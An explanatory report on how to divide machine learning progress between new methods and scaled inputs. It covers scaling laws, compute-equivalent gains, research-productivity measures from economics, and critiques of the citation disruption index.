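# Measuring whether machine learning progress comes from new ideas or scaled inputs

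## Ideas, inputs and what it means to divide progress between them

Machine learning systems are programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They have improved because researchers found better ways to build them, and because developers spent more on computing power, data and staff. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. In an MIT study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80–90% of the performance differences among leading models to the amount of computation used in training.

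Both could be right, partly because the MIT data stop in March 2025 and Kaplan wrote in December 2026. More importantly, "progress came from better methods" can answer several different questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function predicts its data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). Mertens and colleagues estimate it with a common rule of thumb, multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. By that rule, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens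 needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Its error on text held back from training is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left for the next token. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Kaplan points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on it.

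Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure what a finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that models get so close to full marks that their scores no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that addresses this by placing many benchmarks and models on a single scale. A model's score on such a scale is called a capability index.

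A scaling law is a smooth curve that relates performance to compute. One standard version gives the pretraining loss L in terms of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = F + a·N^(−p) + b·D^(−q)

F is the error that remains no matter how large the run is, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. For benchmark scores the curve is S-shaped, because a score cannot pass 100%. Across 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the training compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer (after correcting for random guessing), which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. At that rate, a model at 50% would rise to 69%, while one at 90% would rise only to about 95%.

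With a curve of performance against compute, researchers can state the value of a better method in units of compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that a better method shifts the whole curve, so a developer reaches the same performance with less compute. The factor by which compute falls is the method's compute-equivalent gain. Suppose ten times the compute adds β to the log-odds of a correct answer, and a new method adds δ with compute unchanged. The gain is then 10^(δ/β). If a method adds half as much as a tenfold increase in compute, its gain is the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

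Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year counts as 4 × 10²⁵. This convenient calculation assumes that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large runs, which Ho acknowledges is a simplification.

Much of the interest in these quantities comes from the debate about takeoff, the period in which AI systems would take over AI research and might speed up progress. One widely discussed version is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve software at an accelerating rate while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Whether that could happen depends heavily on how much performance can improve through better methods without more chips, so a wrong division of past progress leads to a wrong forecast.

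### Five cases

In this report, an idea is knowledge of how to do something, which a second laboratory could copy and benefit from without a larger budget. An input is a quantity of something scarce that a developer has to pay for, such as operations, working hours or licensed data. The test for an idea is whether giving it to a rival with the same budget would improve the rival's next model.

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, clearly counts as a new idea, since anyone could read the paper and build one. It displaced an older design, the LSTM, within about a year. It is harder to decide how much of the resulting progress to credit to the idea and how much to inputs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, so much of its present value appeared only because developers later paid for far larger training runs. But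 they would have got much less from the same spending on LSTMs.

The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and named after the model they built with it, is about as pure an idea as the field has. It tells a developer how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. Minimising L in the loss formula above while holding 6·N·D constant makes the best N grow as compute to the power q/(p+q) and the best D as compute to the power p/(p+q). The DeepMind team found p and q to be fairly close, so both N and D should grow roughly as the square root of compute, and a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. An earlier rule had put most of any increase in compute into model size. Other developers can copy the correction for free, but it was partly a product of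 compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, points out that researchers found the error only through a series of very large and expensive training runs.

A better data filter is harder to classify as an idea or an input. A short program that throws out junk web pages is an idea by the test above, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page counts data quality along with algorithms as a source of efficiency gains. But a filter can also be a second large model that scores billions of pages, and a laboratory may also pay experts to write new material or have a stronger model generate it. A rival who receives only the recipe then still has to pay for the experts or the stronger model. The FLOP count of the training run that uses the data omits the money and computation that went into the data.

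A tenfold longer reinforcement learning run seems to be a clear case of scaled inputs, since it applies the same recipe with more compute. The difficulty is in counting that compute. Ho notes that developers publish too little about compute after pretraining for anyone to work out a reliable trend. An analyst who knows only the pretraining figure will see performance rise at unchanged compute and attribute the difference to better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues avoided a related mistake by leaving out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their data did not capture the compute used for that reasoning. Their results therefore describe an older kind of model.

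The discovery that reinforcement learning could produce useful long reasoning at all is also a real idea. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts it among the changes that nobody can sensibly express as efficiency gains. A compute-equivalent gain requires that the old method could have reached the same performance with more compute, and for some abilities it is doubtful that any realistic amount would have been enough.

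A larger research staff is an input, but it isn't part of the training run. Doubling the staff improves a model only once someone finds something, so an account of progress can include staff only as a cause of ideas.

Engineering work is also hard to classify as an idea or an input. The same essay imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity in training, then buys more chips and sees the figure drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers get it back up to 60%, raising output by half with knowledge others could copy. From outside, the company appears only to have added compute and kept utilisation the same. Recording a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplying it by the full growth in compute would count the engineers' work twice.

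### What raised performance, and what produced the methods

Staff and Chinchilla's compute-intensive discovery are hard to classify as ideas or inputs because the classification combines two separate questions. The proximate question is how much of the improvement between two models came from the larger run and how much from better methods. Mertens and colleagues address this question by dividing performance differences among scale, methods that spread across the field, methods particular to one developer, and factors specific to a single model.

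A prior question is where the methods came from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the process simply: researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and the compute is useful only if they have ideas worth testing. In this picture, experiment compute, which a laboratory spends on trying things out, is an input to ideas. It is distinct from the training compute of the model the laboratory eventually releases.

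The two questions can have opposite answers for the same event. Suppose a laboratory trains this year's model with as much compute as last year's, and the new model is much better. The proximate source of the improvement is entirely new ideas. But suppose the laboratory found those ideas by running five times as many experiments with the same staff. Then the source one step back is compute, because it was the only research input that grew.

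According to a report on his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth, and also that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. The two claims are consistent if the first is about training runs and the second is about research.

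Forecasters can settle the question by assumption, sometimes unintentionally. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute spills over into algorithmic progress, and they acknowledge that this rules out a runaway improvement in software alone. The assumption is reasonable for estimating the effect of a compute slowdown, but it means the forecast isn't evidence against a software intelligence explosion. Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a step in that direction, with separate measurements of how much AI research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute.

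### Freezing methods and freezing compute

Even the proximate question has no single answer until someone specifies the counterfactual. A researcher could estimate what last year's methods would have achieved with today's compute budget, or what today's methods would have achieved with last year's.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so at the new scale the better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. If the company used the 2026 algorithms at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 algorithms could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the reduction there is only a factor of 2.5.

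Measured in 2025 algorithms, the total improvement is tenfold regardless of the order of the changes, but the credit each change gets depends on which comes first. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, so factors that multiply become amounts that add.

| Order of the changes | Factor from compute | Factor from methods | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, then new methods | 3 | 3.3 | 48% |
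| New methods, then more compute | 4 | 2.5 | 60% |

The rows would agree if the new algorithms had saved the same factor at every scale. They differ because each change makes the other more valuable, and the facts don't determine how to divide the joint part between them. One fair convention is the Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders and attributes 54% to compute here. Mertens and colleagues use the same kind of averaging to divide up the variation in benchmark scores in their sample.

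When the gap between discovery and use is long enough, the joint part can account for all the measured algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which the field adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. Say the transformer beats the LSTM by some factor at 2018 scale and by ten times that factor at 2025 scale. A researcher who measures efficiency against the LSTM will report a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over seven years in which, by construction, no algorithm improved. The frozen-methods counterfactual attributes all the progress of those years to scaling.

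So the right counterfactual depends on what the answer will be used for. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays roughly constant, so Davidson wants companies to measure new algorithms at the old scale, which gives the factor of 2.5 in his example. Someone asking what would happen if research stalled while data centres kept growing needs the comparison that holds methods fixed.

### What each field counts

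Economists who study innovation mostly measure research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. This ratio measures how much progress a given research effort yields, but it does not identify which discoveries mattered. Unless economists also count experiment compute as an input, a laboratory that buys more of it will look as if its researchers had become more productive.

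Citation analysts use links between papers to calculate a disruption index, or CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. It depends on whether later papers that cite a work also cite the earlier research it built on. The index gives some evidence of whether an idea broke with the past, but it doesn't account for compute or for methods that companies keep secret.

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and calculating how much less training compute, in FLOP, is needed to reach it than before. This proximate measure does not include the resources used to find the improvement.

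If a laboratory doubled its research staff and then cut the compute needed for a given performance by the same factor as the year before, the efficiency researchers would report steady progress, while the economists would report that research productivity had halved. The citation analysts would have nothing to report until the laboratory published its methods and others cited them.

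## Research productivity: progress per researcher

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from four economists, who studied technologies ranging from computer chips to crops. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, began with an equation common to many models of economic growth:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

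Growth is measured proportionally, for example as the yearly percentage increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues gathered data on growth and research effort, then divided growth by effort to get research productivity. The result therefore reflects any error in those two quantities and any influence on growth that the equation leaves out.

### Effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing total spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a scientist in the same country or industry. This gives the number of scientists the budget could hire if all of it went to wages, not the number actually employed.

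*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's OECD review of the evidence, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on R&D in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000 (both adjusted for inflation). Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years. The other half buys $10 million worth of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million worth in 2000, so each scientist has four times as much to work with in 2000.

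Bloom and colleagues deliberately count these as equal efforts. In the growth models they were testing, scientists in a richer economy have better tools, which should keep the growth rate constant without any rise in the effective number of researchers. They found that better tools alone had not been enough.

The method needs a good wage series, which is hard to get. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from Epoch AI, point out that a college graduate of 1949 was a very different worker from one of 2015. They add that doubling a large research budget may not double real research effort, because the extra researchers may be less productive than existing ones.

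The most famous application is to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35% a year, held for half a century. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk that is critical of the study, Bloom and colleagues added up R&D spending at dozens of semiconductor firms and found that the effective number of researchers grew by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to one eighteenth of its starting level. Over 43 years that is a decline of about 7% a year, or a halving roughly every ten years.

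They found similar declines in research productivity elsewhere. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, lists some exceptions. Cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research effort, and in Germany's information services sector, productivity growth per effective researcher was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

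### Why steady growth counts as decline

Under this definition, research productivity falls whenever a technology grows at a constant percentage rate while its research staff expands, so no evidence about the ideas is needed to conclude that it has fallen. Equitable Growth's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a short commentary on an early draft, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

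Clancy uses US corn to show that measured research productivity depends on whether progress is counted in absolute or percentage terms. In his simplified account, agricultural research effort stayed about constant between 1980 and 2008, and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, the same annual gain was 1.5% growth at the start and 1.0% at the end. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by growth rate, but didn't change when measured in bushels.

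One reply is that the growth models predict exponential progress from a fixed group of people with tools that improve along with the economy, not with fixed tools. The data contradict this weaker prediction. The other reply, which What's New Under the Sun finds simpler, is that people care about percentage growth because they are used to it. They expect computers to keep doubling in speed, and meeting that expectation takes more and more effort.

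In computing, the unit of measurement is often a matter of choice, and that choice can determine whether research productivity appears to fall. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Erdil and colleagues convert Elo into software efficiency, treating a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to doubling computing resources. Suppose a fixed team adds 99 points every year to a program that starts at 3,000. The program's Elo rating grows by 3.3% in the first year and more slowly after that, so research productivity falls by this measure. But its efficiency doubles every year, so research productivity is constant when measured in efficiency.

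Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of progress that would eventually grow exponentially if inputs did. Algorithmic efficiency could plausibly meet that condition, but benchmark accuracy cannot because it is capped at 100%.

### Ideas, growth and value

The title of Bloom and colleagues' paper is about ideas, but their calculation is about growth. Growth per researcher is the product of two other quantities:

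growth per researcher = ideas per researcher × growth per idea

Suppose a team finds ten improvements a year, each of which raises efficiency by 5%. Some years later, a team of the same size still finds ten a year, but each raises efficiency by only 2.5%. Growth per researcher has roughly halved, while the number of ideas per researcher has not changed. The commercial value of an idea could also fall because rivals copy each improvement within weeks, even if researchers find as many improvements as before and each one works just as well.

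Asterisk argues that economists have confused these claims. If plant breeders developed better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, crop yields would stagnate and the formula would show research productivity falling. The magazine's main evidence comes from Teresa Fort and four colleagues, who tried to measure ideas more directly by linking census data on US firms to patents. They found that the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending had risen by 50% since 1977, but the ratio varies too much for them to be confident of the increase. They also found that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977, counting patents as breakthroughs if their wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

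The 2026 version of their paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, adds that the relationship between a firm's patenting and its growth in labour productivity has stayed fairly steady. If firms get as many ideas for their money as they used to, and each idea adds about as much to productivity growth, the slowdown must have another cause. Asterisk argues that markets have become worse at rewarding good firms. It cites research finding that the average US firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. The stock market value of the average patent has also fallen.

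This is good evidence against the claim that firms have run short of patentable inventions, but patent counts are an uncertain measure of research output. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can change what a patent count means even when research hasn't changed. Clancy makes a similar point about scientific papers. The number of papers per author was stable through the twentieth century, but this is weak evidence about research productivity if the average paper now contributes less.

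In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a compatible result without counting patents. Using census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they found a sharp rise in the extra output that firms obtained from extra R&D. But they explain that rivals' R&D also became more effective, so each firm's innovations became obsolete sooner, and firms had to spend more just to replace knowledge that had lost its value.

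How much of this carries over to machine learning depends on which output is measured. Weak competition might explain low productivity growth in a national economy, but it can't explain a slowdown in algorithmic efficiency, because a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss does so whether or not anyone buys the model. Faster obsolescence seems more relevant. When a new architecture replaces an old one, years of small improvements to the old one may stop mattering, but the researchers who made them still count as input.

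Another objection is that progress consists mostly of new kinds of technology. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that even if every existing technology gets harder to improve, people make up for it by inventing new ones, as they did when they built cars instead of breeding faster horses. Bloom and colleagues' data on health partly answer this objection. Medicine has moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, yet saving a year of life takes more clinical trials and papers than it used to.

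Clancy concludes that the two sides mostly agree about the data, which show that, with few exceptions, constant proportional progress has needed growing research effort. The data do not show why productivity fell. They also do not show that ideas are harder to find, because nobody has counted ideas. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, an essay on the same dispute, mentions two natural explanations for the fall: scientists have to learn more before they reach the frontier, and earlier scientists took the easy discoveries. Clancy also lists institutional causes that better policy might reverse, such as companies' retreat from basic science and researchers' pursuit of citations. Falling research productivity does not mean that technology has stagnated, since societies have at least partly compensated by doing more research.

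### Machine learning before large language models

Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, applied this method to machine learning in a 2020 master's dissertation. He used 93 benchmarks from computer vision, natural language processing and machine learning on graphs. He measured research input by counting the unique authors who published papers on each topic.

According to a summary in What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu had 56 separate measures of progress in computer vision, where research input grew about tenfold and progress did not speed up. By the formula, research productivity therefore fell by about 90%. He also found more researchers without faster progress in the other two sub-fields.

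The dissertation is now mainly of historical interest. It predates almost all of the growth in large language models, and it counts people but not the compute they used. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling, so progress on any benchmark must eventually slow, however good the research is.

Besiroglu also estimated a knowledge production function, an equation that relates progress to research input and to the level the technology has already reached. Erdil and colleagues use a standard form:

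growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, I is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate. If it is lower, researchers are partly duplicating each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0, it gets no harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research input produces.

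Bloom and colleagues divide growth by the number of researchers, which can't separate duplicated work from ideas getting harder to find. If a field hires quickly and its new staff mostly repeat each other's experiments, growth per researcher falls even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever. Only a positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find.

Separating the two exponents takes much more data than most fields have. Erdil and colleagues tried it with Bloom and colleagues' series for the US economy, which has 67 annual observations. Research input and productivity rose together so closely that the 67 observations were only about as informative as three independent ones for estimating the exponents. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that measured research input had no effect on growth (p = 0.13). They conclude that anyone who believes growth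 in the number of researchers drove US productivity has to believe it for other reasons.

Few people think productivity would have grown as fast without research. The result is still a problem for forecasters, who need to know how much adding researchers would speed up progress and cannot estimate this from the best-known dataset on the subject.

Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, whose developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other on a network of computers. They measured research input by the number of tests completed per day rather than the number of people. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which implies that doubling the amount of testing raises the growth rate by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by about 28%. The effect of testing on progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the developers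 may have run more tests when they expected good results, which would distort the estimate.

The analysis of machine learning itself drew on much less data. It combined earlier estimates of efficiency gains in computer vision from 2012 to 2022 and in reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2019 with counts of publishing authors. The median estimate of β was about 1 in both fields, with 90% intervals from roughly 0.2 to 4. The prior also had a median of 1, so the data narrowed the range without moving its centre. These estimates are compatible with either a mild or a severe decline in the supply of good ideas.

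Douglas and Verstyuk obtained a quite different picture of AI research by defining its output differently. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built an index from 8,858 combinations of machine learning tasks and datasets. It rises when a model sets a record on an existing task and also when researchers introduce a new task, which goes some way towards meeting Guzey and Rischel's objection. They then modelled output as

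Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A now stands for productivity. With productivity fluctuating around a constant average, this fits several decades of papers, patents and benchmark results reasonably well. In recent years their benchmark index has doubled every two and a half to three years, faster than the model predicts.

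Besiroglu found a steep decline in research productivity, while Douglas and Verstyuk found none. Much of the difference is because Douglas and Verstyuk treat the level of performance as the output of research, while Besiroglu, like Bloom and colleagues, uses its rate of growth. Compute also explains part of the difference. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI has used a constant share of all computing power, but they acknowledge that the share has probably risen. The revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Some of the recent progress that their model cannot explain may therefore come from compute they did not count.

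### A worked example with OpenAI's staff

The same calculation is possible for a leading AI company, with algorithmic efficiency as the output and headcount as the input. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had grown to roughly 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. If it meets the plan, its staff will have grown 10.4-fold in about three years, or 2.2-fold a year.

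If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year throughout the period, its continuous growth rate was ln 3, or 1.10. Dividing that rate by staff in thousands gives a research productivity of 1.43 at the start and 0.14 at the end. This is a fall of 90% overall and 54% a year, compared with 7% a year in the semiconductor industry.

That result would be the same for any constant rate of efficiency gains, not just the assumed tripling, because research productivity would still fall exactly as fast as headcount rises. Even if the gains had accelerated from threefold to tenfold a year, research productivity would have fallen by 80%. For OpenAI to keep it constant, efficiency would have had to be growing about 90,000-fold a year by the end of 2026. No plausible research programme could have achieved that, so the fall mostly reflects how quickly the company hired.

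Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort at a company like OpenAI. Epoch AI analysed job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic and found that sales and related work was the largest category at both. What's New Under the Sun considers a similar objection to the corn and semiconductor results, that researchers may have moved on to goals other than yield or transistor density. It responds that for productivity to have stayed constant, the share working on the original goal would have had to fall implausibly far, to about 5% for semiconductors. At OpenAI, the share of staff working on training efficiency would have had to fall by 90%. That still seems too much, but a fall of half would be easy to believe.

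Counting one company's staff exaggerates the growth of input in another way. OpenAI benefits from methods discovered elsewhere, and the number of AI researchers worldwide has surely grown more slowly than the number at one young company. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that in a new field, narrow measures of input often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

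Crowding could explain much of the remaining fall. If the exponent of 0.39 from Stockfish applied to OpenAI, a 10.4-fold increase in staff would raise the growth rate by a factor of only 2.5, even if ideas were no harder to find. Measured research productivity would then fall by 76%. There is no particular reason to think an AI company has the same exponent as a chess program, but one would expect a large fall in output per researcher at any organisation that grew this fast.

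Adding experiment compute to the research input requires an estimate of its growth and a weight. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on experiments, so the closest substitute is total compute spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that this spending grows about 3x per year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. The table below uses the OpenAI figure and assumes that experiments take a constant share of compute spending. It shows the annual fall in research productivity if efficiency gains continue at a constant rate.

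| Staff counted | Compute left out | Compute weighted 0.2 | Compute weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 54% | 57% | 61% |
| Researchers only, if their share of staff halved | 42% | 48% | 56% |

Including compute makes the decline steeper in every case because compute has grown faster than staff. Douglas and Verstyuk inferred the compute weight of 0.2 from the share of revenue that US research organisations pay to their employees. That weight is probably too low for an AI company. Between July and September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, although much of that probably went to serving customers.

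When staff numbers are stable, the weight given to compute can determine whether measured research productivity rises or falls. If a laboratory runs five times as many experiments with the same number of researchers, and its rate of efficiency gains rises by half, its productivity measured by headcount has risen by 50%. With a weight of 0.2 on compute, total input has grown by 38% and productivity has risen by only 9%, while with a weight of 0.5, input has more than doubled and productivity has fallen by a third.

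Bloom and colleagues' method would count compute automatically, because it starts from total R&D spending. It then divides that spending by a scientist's wage to get the number of effective researchers, a step meant for an economy in which equipment improves about as fast as everything else. But computing power gets cheaper much faster than that, so a constant number of effective researchers could be running far more experiments each year.

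Headcount has recently become even less informative, because AI systems now do some of the researchers' work and a count of employees leaves that work out. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month.

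## Disruption indices and other citation measures

The disruption index, or CD index, gives each paper its own score, unlike research productivity, which does not measure individual discoveries. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed the index for patents in 2017, and Wu, Wang and Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019.

### Calculating the index

To score a paper (the "focal paper"), an analyst finds every later paper that cites either the focal paper or anything in its reference list. The later papers fall into three groups:

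- F papers cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- B papers cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

Writing N for the number of papers in each group, the index is

CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it together with its references, and 20 cite only its references. The focal paper's disruption score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. The score would be 1 if all the later papers cited only the focal paper, and −1 if they all cited it together with its references.

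If a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers no longer need to cite that work. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) trace this reasoning partly to Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* The index doesn't measure how many people a paper influenced. With 6, 2 and 2 later papers instead of 60, 20 and 20, the score would still be 0.40.

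The R papers are the biggest problem with the index. They are supposed to lower a paper's score when researchers keep using the older work without citing that paper. But they appear only in the denominator, so they pull both positive and negative scores towards zero. Without them, the score in the example is 40/80 = 0.50. If the 60 and the 20 were swapped, the score would be −0.50 without the R papers and −0.40 with them, so continued use of the older work would make the focal paper look more disruptive. R papers also tend to greatly outnumber the others, which leaves most papers with scores very close to zero.

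Another weakness is that a single shared reference is enough to turn an F paper into a B paper, even if it is a famous work that everyone in the field cites. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, tested variants that require more shared references. In DI5, a B paper counts only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references, and papers that cite one to four of them are excluded. DI5nok also leaves out the R papers ("nok" means "no k", where k is another label for that group). The table applies each version to the example, assuming that 5 of the 20 B papers cite at least five of the references.

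| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CD index | (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20) | 0.40 |
| CD index without R papers | (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) | 0.50 |
| DI5 | (60 − 5)/(60 + 5 + 20) | 0.65 |
| DI5nok | (60 − 5)/(60 + 5) | 0.85 |

Some evidence favors the stricter versions. Bornmann and colleagues compared the variants with experts' labels, such as "new finding", on 120,179 biomedical papers, and DI5 did slightly better than the others. DI5 also did better than the original index in *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020), which used milestone papers chosen by the editors of a physics journal.

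### The reported decline

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) made the index famous. It scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, counting citations from the first five years after publication. The average score for papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The average for patents in computing and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010.

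Two Nobel Prize-winning papers illustrate the scale. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. It replaced earlier models, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, which later biologists had little reason to cite. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it applied an existing theorem that physicists kept citing alongside it. Park and colleagues regard both papers as important, so they don't take a negative score to mean a minor contribution.

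Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. Their result therefore shows a shrinking share of disruptive papers and doesn't imply that breakthroughs have become less frequent. Consistent with the falling scores, common verbs in titles shifted from words such as "produce", "determine" and "measure" in the early decades to words such as "improve", "enhance" and "increase" by 2010. They attribute part of the decline in scores to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

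### Missing references

A paper with no references listed in the database can have no B or R papers, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such records produced most of the reported decline because they are more common among older papers. They found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the main dataset. A bug in the plotting software had left these papers out of a published histogram, although the averages included them. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

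Those papers are only 4.3% of the dataset, but each scores 1, so they add about 0.043 to the overall average. Park and colleagues later reported that an average paper scores 0.040. If both figures describe the same papers, the other 96% average slightly below zero, and the mean depends almost entirely on a small group of records whose accuracy is disputed.

Holst and colleagues also took random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that their databases recorded as having no references, and looked up the originals. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

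Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. The critics had sampled papers from SciSciNet, a free database with far more records that lack references than the commercial database used in 2023. About 20% of the SciSciNet records that Park and colleagues could match to another database were not research. They included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 also appeared in the commercial database, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

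Park and colleagues then ran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for papers without references, on the original data. They still found that papers' scores fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010 (p < 0.001). They point out that this drop is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one, which scores 0.131.

That comparison makes the remaining decline sound more important than it probably is. Leibel and Bornmann's review found mixed evidence on whether Nobel papers score higher than comparable papers. In one study, Nobel papers averaged 0.236 and the comparison papers 0.239. The remaining decline of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original decline in the physical sciences and about a sixth of that in the social sciences. Some of that difference comes from the model's other adjustments for changing citation habits, but most of the original decline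 disappears, whatever the cause.

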